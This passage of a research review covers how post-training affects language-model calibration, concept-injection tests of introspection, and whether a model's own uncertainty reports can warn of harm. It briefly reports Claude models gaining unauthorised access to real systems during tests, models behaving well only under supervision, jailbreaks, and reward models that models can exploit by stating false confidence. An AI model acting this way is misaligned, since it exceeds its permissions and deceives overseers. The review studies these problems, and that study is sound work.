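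Xiao and colleagues say OpenAI first reported the problem in 2023, when it found that GPT-4 was well calibrated after pretraining but poorly calibrated after post-training. In Xiao and colleagues' own multiple-choice tests, four open models with preference training had expected calibration errors (ECEs) of 14 to 20 points. The researchers chose these four partly because their calibration was poor, yet they call the problem universal. Meta's official Llama 3.1 8B was reasonably well calibrated in the same tests.

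Comparing successive versions of one model gives a better idea of which training stage worsens calibration. The Mistral 7B comparison by Nakkiran and colleagues pointed to preference optimisation. *BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) followed Olmo 2 7B, an open model whose developers released a version from every stage, and used the average probability of an answer's tokens as the model's confidence. On trivia questions, the ECE was 16.3 points after SFT, 19.6 after DPO and 21.2 after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Every stage made calibration worse, but about three-quarters of the final error was already present after SFT, which uses the same log loss as pretraining.

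In an earlier experiment, most of the harm to calibration also came from fine-tuning. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, fine-tuned the base model LLaMA 7B on example instructions and answers, then trained it further with reinforcement learning from ranked answers. They tested it on predicting ordinary text, completing facts from Wikipedia and answering multiple-choice questions. Fine-tuning generally harmed calibration on all three, and the harm grew as training continued. Reinforcement learning added no significant harm, even after three passes through the data.

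Overfitting could explain how a proper loss can do this, and two details are consistent with it. Examples that GPT had generated from a few seed tasks did more damage than the more varied examples from thousands of volunteers. Training only a small set of added parameters (a LoRA) did much less damage than changing the whole model. The log loss rewards accurate probabilities only on the data it averages over. When a model goes through a small set of examples several times, it can lower the loss by becoming more certain of those answers, and the certainty carries over to other questions. Nakkiran and colleagues explain the overconfidence of image classifiers in much the same way.

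The finding that reinforcement learning did no further harm to calibration is less certain. Zhu and colleagues used LoRA for that stage, which their results had shown to protect calibration. They also tested only one small model, which fine-tuning had already made overconfident before reinforcement learning began.

Training on right-or-wrong rewards has since become much more common. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several responses to each question and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. On problems from the 2024 AIME, a US mathematics competition, the model's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98 and varied much less between responses. Overconfidence, measured as expected calibration error (ECE) using only the bins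 where confidence exceeds accuracy, rose from 31.2 to 36.2 points. Most of the overconfidence was therefore present before the GRPO training began, when the model had already been through post-training.

Ma and colleagues argue that the increase follows from the reward. A model can earn the maximum reward on a question by putting all its probability on a single right response, though it would do equally well by spreading its probability over several right responses. Certainty does no harm on training questions that the model gets right. But a small change to a question can change its answer completely while hardly changing the model's probabilities, so the model stays certain and is now wrong. On this account, RLVR does most harm on questions that resemble the training data without matching it.

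But the effect is not always visible. In *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026) applied RLVR to three models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, using 10,000 questions that require combining facts. They measured confidence by how well sampled answers agreed in meaning. Averaged over four sets of questions, the ECE changed by less than 1.5 points in each model, and in Qwen it fell slightly. The different tasks, amounts of training and measures of confidence could all explain why this result differs from Ma's.

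### Reward models that favour confident wording

Preference training can also distort a model's stated confidence. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a reward model on people's choices between answers, then use it to score responses. Leng and colleagues tested whether reward models score confident answers higher regardless of quality. They took about 3,000 pairs of answers, each with a better and a worse one, and added a line stating a randomly chosen confidence, either high (7 to 10 out of 10) or low (0 to 3). The models they tested included ArmoRM, a conventional reward model, and Tulu 2 DPO, a language model that can also score answers through the DPO formula above. The percentages below come from their counts.

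| Comparison | ArmoRM | Tulu 2 DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred the worse answer when neither stated a confidence | 8% | 25% |
| Preferred high confidence on two copies of the better answer | 97% | 60% |
| Preferred high confidence on two copies of the worse answer | 87% | 59% |
| Preferred the worse answer with high confidence to the better one with low | 59% | 36% |

Adding random confidence scores to answers was enough to make the reward model ArmoRM prefer the worse answer more often than not. A model trained with such a reward model can raise its reward by claiming to be certain. Leng and colleagues found that models with preference training mostly stated confidence near the top of the scale, while their supervised fine-tuned (SFT) versions used a wider range.

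They conclude that ordinary preference training makes calibration worse, but ECE rose in only 11 of their 24 comparisons and fell in the other 13. The comparisons covered two models before and after the training, on six sets of questions, with and without written reasoning. One reason ECE fell is that accuracy often improved. On school mathematics with written reasoning, the Llama model's accuracy rose from 55% to 74% and its ECE fell from 44 to 26 points. If the model was overconfident at every confidence level, its average stated confidence must have risen from about 98.5% to 99.6%, so its ECE fell only because it became more accurate.

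Leng and colleagues tried two remedies. In the first, they trained the reward model to prefer high confidence on good answers and low confidence on bad ones. The share of bad answers on which it preferred high confidence fell from 94% to 38%. In the second, they left the reward model alone and added a bonus to its score r:

2(r − r̄)(s − 0.5)

Here r̄ is a running average of scores and s is the stated confidence, from 0 to 1. High confidence raises the reward for an above-average answer and lowers it for a below-average one.

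On a set of common-sense questions, the first remedy reduced the Llama model's ECE from 17.3 points to 12.1, and the second reduced it to 4.6. Both brought the stated confidence closer to the average accuracy, but neither made it much better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. The AUROC for that was between 0.56 and 0.58 with all three methods. This may be partly because the bonus is linear in s. Unlike the squared penalty, it is highest at one end of the scale, so a model gains nothing by stating an intermediate confidence honestly.

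### Distorted scores that still rank answers

An overconfident model's probabilities can still help flag its wrong answers. If a model gives all its right answers a probability of 99% and all its wrong answers 95%, it may be badly overconfident, yet a threshold of 97% would separate the two perfectly. Plaut and colleagues found a weaker version of this pattern in chat models on multiple-choice questions. The probabilities were miscalibrated but still tended to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, the agreement among sampled answers before any further training gave ECEs of 17 to 26 points but AUROCs of 0.74 to 0.79.

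The useful signal of uncertainty can also appear in different places depending on the kind of post-training. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (Li, Du and colleagues, July 2026) compared three methods. The comparison is unusually well controlled because every version started from the same model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and used the same mathematics problems. The SFT version learned from a larger model's correct solutions. The RL version was rewarded for correct final answers. The third version used on-policy distillation, in which the model writes its own solutions and learns to match the larger model's probabilities for every token.

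They measured confidence as the average of −log p over the most likely candidates for the next token. This number is high when one candidate dominates, because the others have tiny probabilities. For example, it is 2.3 for two candidates with probabilities of 0.98 and 0.01, and 0.7 when both have a probability of 0.5. They tested whether the model's confidence before it wrote anything predicted which problems it would solve. Then they sampled many complete solutions and compared an ordinary majority vote with a vote among only the most confident 10%. They averaged the results over four sets of problems.

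| Further training | AUROC before reasoning | Accuracy, all solutions voting | Accuracy, most confident 10% voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.594 | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| SFT | 0.526 | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| RL | 0.320 | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| Distillation | 0.644 | 58.5% | 53.5% |

Distillation gave the best confidence signal before reasoning, and RL gave the best one afterwards. During reasoning, the researchers abandoned solutions when confidence fell too low, and SFT did best on the competition problems. Cutting the text to 30% of its usual length with this method raised the SFT version's accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 18.8% to 26.9%. But distillation gained more than SFT on MATH500, the largest and statistically most reliable of the four sets.

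Li, Du and colleagues attribute the pattern to what each objective scores. SFT scores every token of a solution, so confidence stays meaningful throughout, but the finished solutions resemble the teacher's and are hard to tell apart. Because RL scores only the outcome, early confidence means little, and right and wrong solutions separate once the model commits to an approach. The objective does not obviously explain why the distilled model became more confident in wrong solutions than in right ones towards the end.

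Reversing the ranking would raise the RL version's score from 0.320 to 0.680, which is better than distillation's. So this model's confidence before reasoning did carry information about difficulty, but it tended to be higher on harder problems. A developer would have to know that in advance to use the signal, and anyone who took high confidence as reassurance would be misled. All four sets are mathematics. The starting model had also already been through post-training, so the experiment can't show what happens to a base model's signal.

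### Rewards for honest confidence

Adding a calibration reward can reduce accuracy, which isn't apparent from the formula for RLCR. When Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR and with another method that combines accuracy and calibration, both methods reduced overconfidence, but the resulting models solved fewer problems than one trained with plain RLVR. They attribute this to a conflict between the two goals. Calibration training lowers an overconfident model's confidence. If the model's more confident solutions are also more often right, one way to lower confidence is to write fewer of them, which reduces accuracy. The best possible model under RLCR would still be accurate and well calibrated, so the conflict affects the course of training but doesn't change the optimum.

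Their remedy, decoupled calibration policy optimisation (DCPO), has the model write its solution first and then its confidence. DCPO rewards the solution tokens only for correctness and the confidence tokens only for calibration. The confidence target also includes the share of correct answers among all responses sampled for that question, which is less noisy than a single success or failure. Over five sets of mathematics problems, DCPO matched the accuracy of plain RLVR and beat RLCR by 4.3 percentage points. Its ECE was 12.8 points, compared with 43.5 before training.

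A smoother target may also help confidence transfer to new kinds of question. In *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to state the chance that an answer it had already given was wrong. They rewarded one version based on the squared penalty. For the other, they sampled several answers to each question, measured how widely their meanings spread, and used a separate set of labelled questions to convert the spread into a probability of error. They gave this version a larger reward the closer its stated number was to that probability. They trained both versions on trivia and also tested them on school mathematics.

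| Version | Trivia: ECE | Trivia: AUROC | Mathematics: ECE | Mathematics: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training, with written reasoning | 34.2 points | 0.66 | 22.3 points | 0.62 |
| Squared penalty | 15.7 points | 0.83 | 33.3 points | 0.67 |
| Spread of sampled answers | 7.2 points | 0.82 | 3.2 points | 0.67 |

The squared penalty improved calibration on trivia but made it worse on mathematics. The reward is proper, but like any proper score, it guarantees honest confidence only on the questions it averages over. The other version stayed calibrated on mathematics, though it ranked answers no better there. The result comes from one model and one new kind of question, so it needs repeating.

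Stated confidence also depends on wording. In a Llama model trained with RLCR, Yu and colleagues found that responses giving the same answer in different words often came with different numbers. They therefore trained the spread of answers itself. Their method, calibration with semantic reward (CSR), samples eight answers to a question and adds to the usual reward a bonus of

a for a right answer

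1 − a for a wrong answer

where a is the share of the other seven answers that agree with it. A right answer that agrees with five of the others earns 5/7, and a wrong answer that agrees with five earns 2/7. Ordinary RLVR gives every wrong answer zero, so a model can settle on one wrong answer and repeat it without losing anything. CSR makes that repetition costly. The bonus can't replace the usual reward, because when nearly all answers are wrong, a model can collect most of it by scattering its mistakes.

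The table shows ECE in points, then AUROC, averaged over one familiar and three new sets of questions. For RLCR, confidence is the stated number, and for the others it comes from agreement among samples.

| Training | Llama | Qwen | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.3 / 0.75 | 25.9 / 0.79 | 20.1 / 0.74 |
| RLVR | 18.6 / 0.77 | 25.8 / 0.78 | 20.6 / 0.75 |
| RLCR | 16.3 / 0.70 | 19.9 / 0.70 | 18.4 / 0.68 |
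| CSR | 10.8 / 0.83 | 11.1 / 0.87 | 13.0 / 0.80 |

CSR improved both measures in all three models, and accuracy on the new sets stayed close to its starting level. But a user has to sample several answers to measure a CSR model's confidence, whereas an RLCR model outputs its confidence in a single response.

Sampling a model repeatedly also fails to show alternatives if training has taught it to give one answer. Puri and colleagues extended RLCR so that a model lists several answers, each with its own confidence. Given a patient's symptoms, for example, a model listed tuberculosis at 40% and pneumonia and bronchitis at 30% each. On medical cases, the extended model found more of the correct diagnoses than three separate samples from an RLCR model did, but its top answer was right 43% of the time, compared with 55% for RLCR.

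These results make it hard to attribute poor calibration to one stage of training. SFT can harm calibration even though it keeps the log loss, and reinforcement learning can improve it if the reward includes a suitable penalty. The form of the loss matters, but the benefit of a proper loss depends on what it scores and the data it covers. DPO's loss is proper for people's preferences, and SFT's for a few thousand example answers. Pretraining has the advantage in both respects because it scores the text itself, covers a very wide range of subjects, and usually stops before the model overfits.

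### Whether the signal is lost or hidden

If post-training only hides a base model's calibration, the base model might still supply a calibrated confidence for the post-trained model's answers. Tan and colleagues let a post-trained model answer a question, then fed the question and answer to its base model and used the average probability of the answer's tokens as the confidence. On trivia questions, this reduced the ECE of Llama 3.1 8B from 17.3 points to 3.1. In nearly all their tests, which covered three models and five sets of questions, the method also beat every alternative that needs no labelled answers. But calibration errors were still large on harder sets. On Natural Questions, which come from real web searches, the ECE fell from 45.3 points to 24.6, so the base model's own confidence was still far too high.

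That method shows what the base model knows, not what the post-trained model has kept. A second version is more revealing. Tan and colleagues learned a linear map from the post-trained model's final activations h to the base model's:

h_base ≈ W h + b

They then passed the result through the base model's output layer. Once W and b are fixed, the base model no longer has to process the question. The map lowered Olmo 2's ECE on trivia to 5.8 points after SFT, 2.7 after DPO and 3.1 after RLVR. Tan and colleagues conclude that post-training doesn't entirely erase the calibration information, since such a simple transformation can recover it.

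The conclusion is reasonable, but a lower ECE alone doesn't prove it, because a map that made every answer less confident would also reduce overconfidence. Temperature scaling does roughly that, using a single number fitted to labelled answers to adjust all of a model's confidence scores. On trivia it brought the Llama model's ECE down to 2.3 points, lower than either version of BaseCal. Much of the damage may therefore be a general inflation of confidence, with little change in how the answers rank by confidence. In the map's favour, it worked about as well on question sets it was not trained on, while temperature scaling's ECE rose by an average of 8.9 points on them.

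Further training can also restore calibration. Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned their four overconfident models on 3,000 multiple-choice questions with the log loss. The ECEs fell from 14–20 points to 2–7 points, and accuracy rose slightly. The ECE also fell in all four models on science questions from a dataset not used in the fine-tuning. When they trained for higher accuracy, calibration worsened again, even when the loss included a term that penalised miscalibration. Training on that term alone made the models guess at random, which gave an ECE near zero and an accuracy of 25%.

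The base model isn't always the best source of confidence scores. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) compares scores from the base model with the agreement among a model's own answers, using five Qwen3 models that reason before answering. The base model's scores did worse with every model and on every set of questions. Written reasoning may be part of the reason, since base models lose their calibration when they reason at length, and Tan and colleagues didn't test long reasoning. But the two studies also used different models, so written reasoning can't be shown to be the whole reason. The reasoning models' own answers still contained a usable signal, though finding it required repeated sampling.

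## Whether a model can detect changes to its own internal state

Probes, repeated sampling and a separate base model can all recover uncertainty that a model's answer leaves out. The fourth premise requires the model itself to detect such a signal and report it. A model's report of uncertainty about a question is weak evidence of this, because the model may be relying only on the question's text. A model that says it doesn't know an athlete may have failed to recall him, or it may only be reacting to a name that would look obscure to any reader. A stricter test is to alter the model's activations, leave the text unchanged, and test whether the model notices.

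### What counts as introspection

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025) sets four conditions for calling a model's description of its own state introspective. First, the description has to be accurate. Second, it has to depend on the state, so that a different state would produce a different description. A model that calls itself a transformer is accurate but fails this condition, because it says so only as a result of training. Third, the state has to influence the description internally, which excludes a model that infers from its own earlier replies that someone has tricked it. Fourth, the model has to register its state before putting it into words. A model stimulated so that it is bound to write "love" fails this condition when it completes "I am thinking about" with that word, because it has not first recognised its state.

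*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) defines introspection more practically, as a process that yields information about a system's internal states more reliably than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) show in *Can LLMs Introspect?* how a test can fail this standard. In an earlier experiment, researchers sorted sentences into two groups according to a model's activations, and the model learned from examples to predict the group of a new sentence. Its success need not have come from access to its own activations, because a simple classifier did at least as well using only the vectors that represent the words before the model processes them. When Singh and colleagues instead grouped the sentences by an arbitrary direction in the activations, unrelated to meaning, the model did little better than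 if it had always chosen the larger group.

### Concept injection

Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, avoided this problem with concept injection. To get a vector for "bread", he recorded a model's activations at one layer as it was about to answer "Tell me about bread", then subtracted the average for 100 other words:

v = h(bread) − average h(other words)

He then added this vector, multiplied by a number that set the injection's strength, to the activations during an unrelated conversation, much as Ferrando and colleagues did with their features for names. In that conversation, he told the model that he could inject "thoughts" into its mind and would do so on half the trials. He then asked whether it detected one and, if so, what it was about.

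Naming an injected concept is easier than detecting that it was injected. The bread vector makes words about bread more likely, so a model that has already written "The thought is about" will tend to continue with "bread", whether or not it has noticed anything. But the vector doesn't represent the idea that someone has injected a thought, so to correctly answer whether it detects one, the model has to compute whether its state fits the rest of the conversation. Lindsey therefore counted a trial as a success only if the model claimed to detect a thought before it mentioned the word.

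The best models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, succeeded on about 20% of trials when the injection was made about two-thirds of the way through the layers and at the most effective strength. None of the Claude models that Anthropic had released to customers gave a false alarm in 100 trials without an injection. To check whether the models claimed detection only so they could mention the word, Lindsey told Opus 4.1 that it could talk about any concept if it detected nothing. Opus 4.1 still succeeded on 18% of 50 trials.

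Another experiment tested a more natural use of introspection. Lindsey asked a model what word came to mind when it read a sentence, but forced it to answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread". When he asked whether it had meant to say that, it usually replied that it was an accident. But if he had injected the "bread" vector into its activations on the earlier sentence, it often said it had meant the word and made up a reason for it. The model apparently checks the word against a record of what it was about to say, which the injection had altered.

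Lindsey calls the ability highly unreliable. Researchers can check only whether the model detected and correctly named the injected concept, so the model may have invented any further description, such as a thought feeling "overly intense". Results also depend on the prompt. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, only two of 50 responses suggested introspection.

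The base models he tested had fairly high false-alarm rates and no net success. But the Claude models differ in many ways, and he could not say whether the differences among the post-trained models came from pretraining or post-training.

### Where in training the ability appears

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used open models to investigate which training stage produces the ability to detect injected thoughts. The base version of Gemma 3 27B claimed to detect a thought in 42.3% of trials without an injection and, except at the highest injection strength, in 39.5% to 41.7% of trials with one, so at those strengths its claims were not evidence of an injection. The post-trained version detected 38.2% of injections, averaged over 500 concepts, with no false alarms. Its detection rate varied widely by concept, from 100% for garlic to 0% for silk.

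Olmo 3.1 32B allows a finer comparison because, like Olmo 2, it is available from every training stage. The base and SFT versions both raised many false alarms. These fell to about zero only after DPO, the first stage at which the model could tell whether there had been an injection. Macar and colleagues then briefly trained the SFT version themselves on 5,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The table shows the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate, so a negative number means that the model claimed detection more often when there was no injection than when there was one.

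| Further training | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| None (SFT version) | −11.5 |
| Standard DPO | +14.4 |
| A different loss that also contrasts the two answers | +14.3 |
| DPO with preferred and rejected answers randomly swapped | +0.6 |
| DPO with every pair reversed | −21.8 |
| SFT on the preferred answers | −13.5 |
| SFT on the preferred answers, with a penalty for moving away from the starting model | −15.6 |
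| DPO applied directly to the base model | +8.4 |

The model had to learn to favour good answers over worse ones, not just see good answers, and the direction of the preference mattered. The subject of the answers made little difference. Training on code alone gave +8.3 points, on mathematics alone +7.8, and on multilingual data alone +14.9.

A model that always answered "no" would have no false alarms, but it would score zero. DPO evidently did more than teach the model to always answer "no", though the effect was small. Even after standard DPO, the Olmo model both detected and correctly named only 7% of injected concepts. The result also depended on β, the constant in DPO's formula, and disappeared at a β of 0.5. The best version of this short training brought Gemma's base model to only +4.6 points, compared with +38.2 for Google's official model, so something else in Google's post-training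 must matter too.

### Evidence features and gate features

Macar and colleagues also traced how the post-trained Gemma reaches its answer. They used transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but break down the computation inside a layer, and found a two-stage circuit.

1. In the layers just after the injection, a very large number of "evidence" features become more active as the injection gets stronger. Each responds to disturbances in its own direction. Some concern the injected concept, such as a feature for geological terms when the concept is granite, while others respond to interjections and changes of subject in informal text.
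2. These features suppress "gate" features in later layers. The gates are most active when there is no injection, and they push the model towards answering "no". With the gates suppressed, the model can answer "yes".

To test this, Macar and colleagues set the main gates back to their no-injection levels during injection trials, and detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. Copying the gates' injection-trial activity into trials without an injection made the model claim detection up to 25.1% of the time. Resetting the gates had less effect on naming. When the researchers forced the model to begin by saying it had detected a thought, the reset lowered the rate at which it named the right concept from 57.7% to 46.2%. Detection and naming therefore rely largely on different mechanisms.

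The model answers "no" by default, as in one of Kazei's two arrangements for refusals, and this can hide changes it has detected. Removing the direction associated with refusals raised Gemma's detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8% at a lower injection strength, while false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%. Adding a trained vector to one layer raised detection of new concepts by about 75 percentage points with no false alarms.

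### A signal that fades before the answer

A model's answer may deny an injection that its middle layers have registered. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a post-trained open model. They injected a concept while the model processed the opening exchange of a conversation, then removed it before asking their question. The only trace of the injection was in the stored results of the model's earlier computation, which language models keep to avoid reprocessing the whole text for each new token.

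When researchers asked the model only whether it detected an injected thought, the probability of "yes" was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. They then added a document to the prompt that explained how a language model could have access to its earlier states and included the abstract of Lindsey's paper. That probability rose to 39.9% with an injection but only to 0.8% without one.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues used the logit lens to see where the signal was lost. This method passes a middle layer's activations through the model's output layer to get token probabilities. The injection was in layers 21 to 42 of 64. A difference between injected and ordinary conversations appeared at about layer 48, peaked around layers 58 to 62, and shrank sharply in the last two or three layers. They suggest three explanations but tested none of them: post-training may have taught the model to deny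 that it can detect changes to its internal state, claims of this ability may be rare in the pretraining text, or the model may default to "no" when a question is strange.

The effect of the prompt is hard to interpret. The model was about as accurate when the researchers falsely told it that they had fine-tuned it, so it apparently couldn't tell what kind of change they had made. Asking whether some concept seemed "particularly salient" worked well even without a document, but a model could answer that from the concept's direct effect on its state, without noticing anything wrong. In Llama 3.3 70B, the informative document had the opposite effect, reducing accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

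### Training a model to detect injections

Training a model directly on this task produces much higher success rates. In *Training Introspective Behavior*, Fonseca Rivera (2025) fine-tuned DeepSeek-7B to name a concept injected at the last token of the prompt, and to deny detecting anything when there was no injection. Before training, the model succeeded in one of 240 trials and gave four false alarms in 60. Afterwards, it detected and named 85% of 20 new concepts at the best injection strength and 70% across all strengths, with no false alarms in 60 trials.

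Fonseca Rivera used supervised fine-tuning, which in Macar's experiments did not produce the ability to detect injections. The results differed because Macar's preferred answers had nothing to do with injections, while Fonseca Rivera's examples showed the model exactly when to report one. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) also used supervised training, to teach small models to identify which sentence an injection had affected. The next-token loss can therefore teach a model to report a disturbance if the data tie the report to the disturbance. Ordinary text does not tie them together, because the people who wrote it knew nothing about the activations of a model later trained on it.

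Fonseca Rivera acknowledges that the trained model may only have learned to translate certain activation patterns into words. It could do this even for concepts absent from its training, without representing that its state had changed.

### Whether pretraining supplies the ability

These results leave open how much of the ability exists before post-training. Five thousand preference pairs about code or mathematics could hardly teach a model to recognise disturbances in thousands of directions, so DPO probably builds on something the model already had. The evidence features also suggest this, since a feature for geology or for interjections is useful for predicting text. Lindsey notes that no model was exposed to concept injection during training, so the mechanism must have developed for some other purpose. He suggests that the check on forced words may have developed to track how surprising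 the text has been so far, which pretraining would reward because it helps a model predict what comes next.

But Macar and colleagues conclude that post-training develops the gates rather than just uncovering them. In the post-trained Gemma, the most important gate is clearly most active when nothing is injected. This pattern is much weaker in the base model, and it is absent there for two other gates. Their summary describes the circuit as absent from base models, which is a little too strong for the most important gate.

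The base model's answers can't show whether it detects changes to its internal state. The model only continues text, and the prompt is the start of a dialogue between a researcher and an AI. A continuation in which the AI detects something is at least as plausible as one in which it doesn't, so the model could output a claim of detection 40% of the time whatever its activations contained. Similarly, the Classical Chinese model's perplexity distinguished real events from invented ones, but its expressions of doubt did not. A better test would be to apply the logit lens to base and post-trained versions of one model, as Pearson-Vogel and colleagues propose.

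Most likely, pretraining supplies features that respond to a disturbance, and post-training builds most of the path from those features to an answer. The same division appeared with unfamiliar names, where the base Gemma 2 already had the signal and the chat version used it to refuse to answer. However, Macar compared training stages in only two model families, and every model in these studies learned from text first, so the experiments don't show whether a network pretrained on labels or rewards would have similar features.

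### A bias towards "yes"

An injection might make a model more likely to answer "yes" to any question, and *Detecting the Disturbance* (Hahami, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) found this in Llama 3.1 8B. At the earliest layer and highest strength, an injection raised the score for "yes" relative to "no" by 3.19 on questions about an injected thought and by 3.22 on unrelated questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts had a correlation of 0.999.

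In larger models, this bias explains only some of the results. Lindsey found that injections didn't make Claude answer "yes" to unrelated questions. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, used questions closer to the original. At many layers, Qwen3 235B was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself. In 29% of trials at one of the better layers, it claimed to feel as though it had hands, but at those layers it claimed to detect an injected thought in itself more often than it gave any of the false answers.

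Hahami and colleagues also devised a test that a model can't pass just by being biased towards "yes". They injected a concept into one of ten sentences and asked the same small Llama model which one. It answered correctly up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing, but only when they injected the concept in the first few layers.

A forum post, *Introspection or entropy?*, proposes a subtler explanation, that injections make a model less certain of any answer. If "yes" and "no" are the only possible answers, the probability of "yes" depends on its score minus the score for "no". A change in this difference affects the probability much less when one answer is already nearly certain. Raising the difference from −8 to −4 raises the probability of "yes" from 0.03% to 1.8%, which would be too small a change to notice in a few trials. Raising it from −2 to 2, also 4 points, raises the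 probability from 12% to 88%. A control question with an obvious answer can therefore seem unaffected by an injection that changes its score difference as much as that of a less certain question.

In the post's tests on 14 open models, injections on average shifted answers to the question about injected thoughts no more than answers to factual questions, though some models showed large differences in one direction or the other. As the explanation predicts, answers moved towards "yes" on questions with an obvious "no", and tended to move towards "no" on questions with an obvious "yes". When the question named a concept, no model was significantly more likely to say "yes" if that concept was the one injected.

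This is a good reason to distrust yes-or-no tests that compare only probabilities. But pushing d towards zero can at most make "yes" and "no" equally likely, so it can't by itself explain why Gemma detected 55 of Macar's 500 concepts at least 90% of the time. Macar and colleagues also injected some vectors in both directions. In 23.3% of pairs of easily detected concepts, the model claimed detection after both opposite injections, which a single direction favouring "yes" could not cause.

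### Detecting that something is wrong, but not what

Models that detect an injection may be responding to its size or to a general irregularity, though size alone doesn't fit the evidence. Singh and colleagues point out that a program that printed "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceeded a certain size would detect injections well without monitoring itself in any interesting sense. But in Pearson-Vogel's experiment, random noise as large as the concept vectors had almost no effect on the answers, and Macar and colleagues found that the size of a concept's vector didn't explain how often Gemma detected it.

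It is harder to rule out that the models are responding to irregularity in general. Singh and colleagues added trials in which they left the activations alone and told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, which had both detected injections more often than chance, often reported an injected thought in these trials too. When the researchers offered "a manipulated prompt" as a third answer, neither model could reliably tell the two interventions apart. They conclude that the models may be detecting anomalies in general, with no special access to their own states.

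Lederman and Mahowald think that a model detects that something is unusual, then infers or makes up what it was. Wrong guesses support this interpretation. When Qwen3 235B detected an injected thought but misidentified it, its answer was "apple" 74.8% of the time. They argue that if detection depended on the thought's content, wrong guesses would resemble the injected concept.

A general anomaly detector might be more useful for noticing unfamiliar situations than one that responds only to injections. But it would have to respond to anomalies that arise naturally, which these experiments don't test.

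### Why an injection is a poor stand-in for an unfamiliar situation

An injection creates a conflict between a model's internal state and its input text. For example, the model may have a strong representation of bread during an unrelated conversation. An unfamiliar input may not create such a conflict. When a user asks about Roman Lewandowicz, the activations follow from the question in the normal way, even though the training data lacked the fact needed to answer it. A mechanism that compares the model's state with its context might therefore not detect a problem.

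The injected concepts are also familiar. Bread and garlic occur constantly in training text, and only their appearance at that moment is odd. Random vectors correspond to no particular concept, so they are closer to something new. Opus 4.1 noticed them less easily. It detected none until they were as large as a concept vector at four times the usual strength, and then it succeeded in only nine of 100 trials. In Gemma, the vectors that were easiest to detect were associated with words like "facts" and "knowledge", and the hardest with "confused" and "ambiguous". If that pattern extends beyond injected concepts, confusion would be among the harder states for the model to notice.

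Models also do poorly at detecting quantisation, in which developers store a model's parameters with less numerical precision to save memory. This is common in ordinary use and slightly changes every computation. *Anosognosia in LLMs* (2026) asked models whether they had an anomaly, whether they were quantised and how many bits their parameters used. The models could not answer reliably, and their answers did not change meaningfully when the precision fell from 16 bits to 8. A change that small may leave little to detect, but it does not represent a particular concept, and nobody had told the models to expect it.

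## Whether a model's own report of uncertainty can serve as a warning

A model that can't reliably report a change to its own activations might still give useful warnings, because warnings can prevent some harm even if they are sometimes wrong. The argument for relying on such warnings has four premises.

1. Harm often happens in situations unlike the model's training.
2. The model registers that the situation is unfamiliar.
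3. It reports this before it does any damage.
4. Somebody acts on the report.

Fairly small gaps in each premise compound. Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of harm comes from unfamiliar situations, that the model detects 80% of those situations, that it gives timely reports of 80% of the ones it detects, and that people act on 80% of the reports. The reports would then prevent 0.8⁴, or about 41%, of the harm.

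### Whether harm comes from unfamiliar situations

Plaut argues that harm is linked to unfamiliarity. Developers would presumably not release a system that did harm during training, so if it does harm later, the likely cause is some difference between training and use. For example, US investigators found that a self-driving car hit a pedestrian partly because it couldn't identify someone crossing away from a crosswalk.

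Plaut also counts some less obvious cases. Jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's safeguards, succeed when the model's training to refuse harmful requests doesn't carry over to them. A model that behaves well only under supervision also meets a new situation when the supervision ends. This broad definition makes the first premise easier to defend but weakens the third, because a model that misbehaves because supervision has ended has detected the change and has no reason to report it.

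Plaut accepts that the link has exceptions. Developers may have missed a rare fault during training, or found it and judged it acceptable. Several agents can also cause harm together even if each would be safe alone.

Some recent incidents fit the exceptions better than the rule. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests, after a misconfigured test environment let them reach the internet. In a fourth case, at the UK's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 had internet access by design and took unauthorised actions. Anthropic blames poor operational security, motivated reasoning by the models, and their willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. It had described both of the models' tendencies in earlier reports. Still, the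 accidental internet connection departed from the intended test, and a model that stopped to ask about it might have prevented some of the harm.

Many unfamiliar situations are harmless, so Haider and colleagues treat a detector as only one part of a safety argument. They say designers should first define the conditions the system is meant for and identify the kinds of unknown event that could arise there. Designers can then build a detector for those events, choose its threshold, and choose a fallback policy for when it raises an alarm. Some systems can simply do nothing when that happens, but a car on a motorway can't.

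### Asking for help

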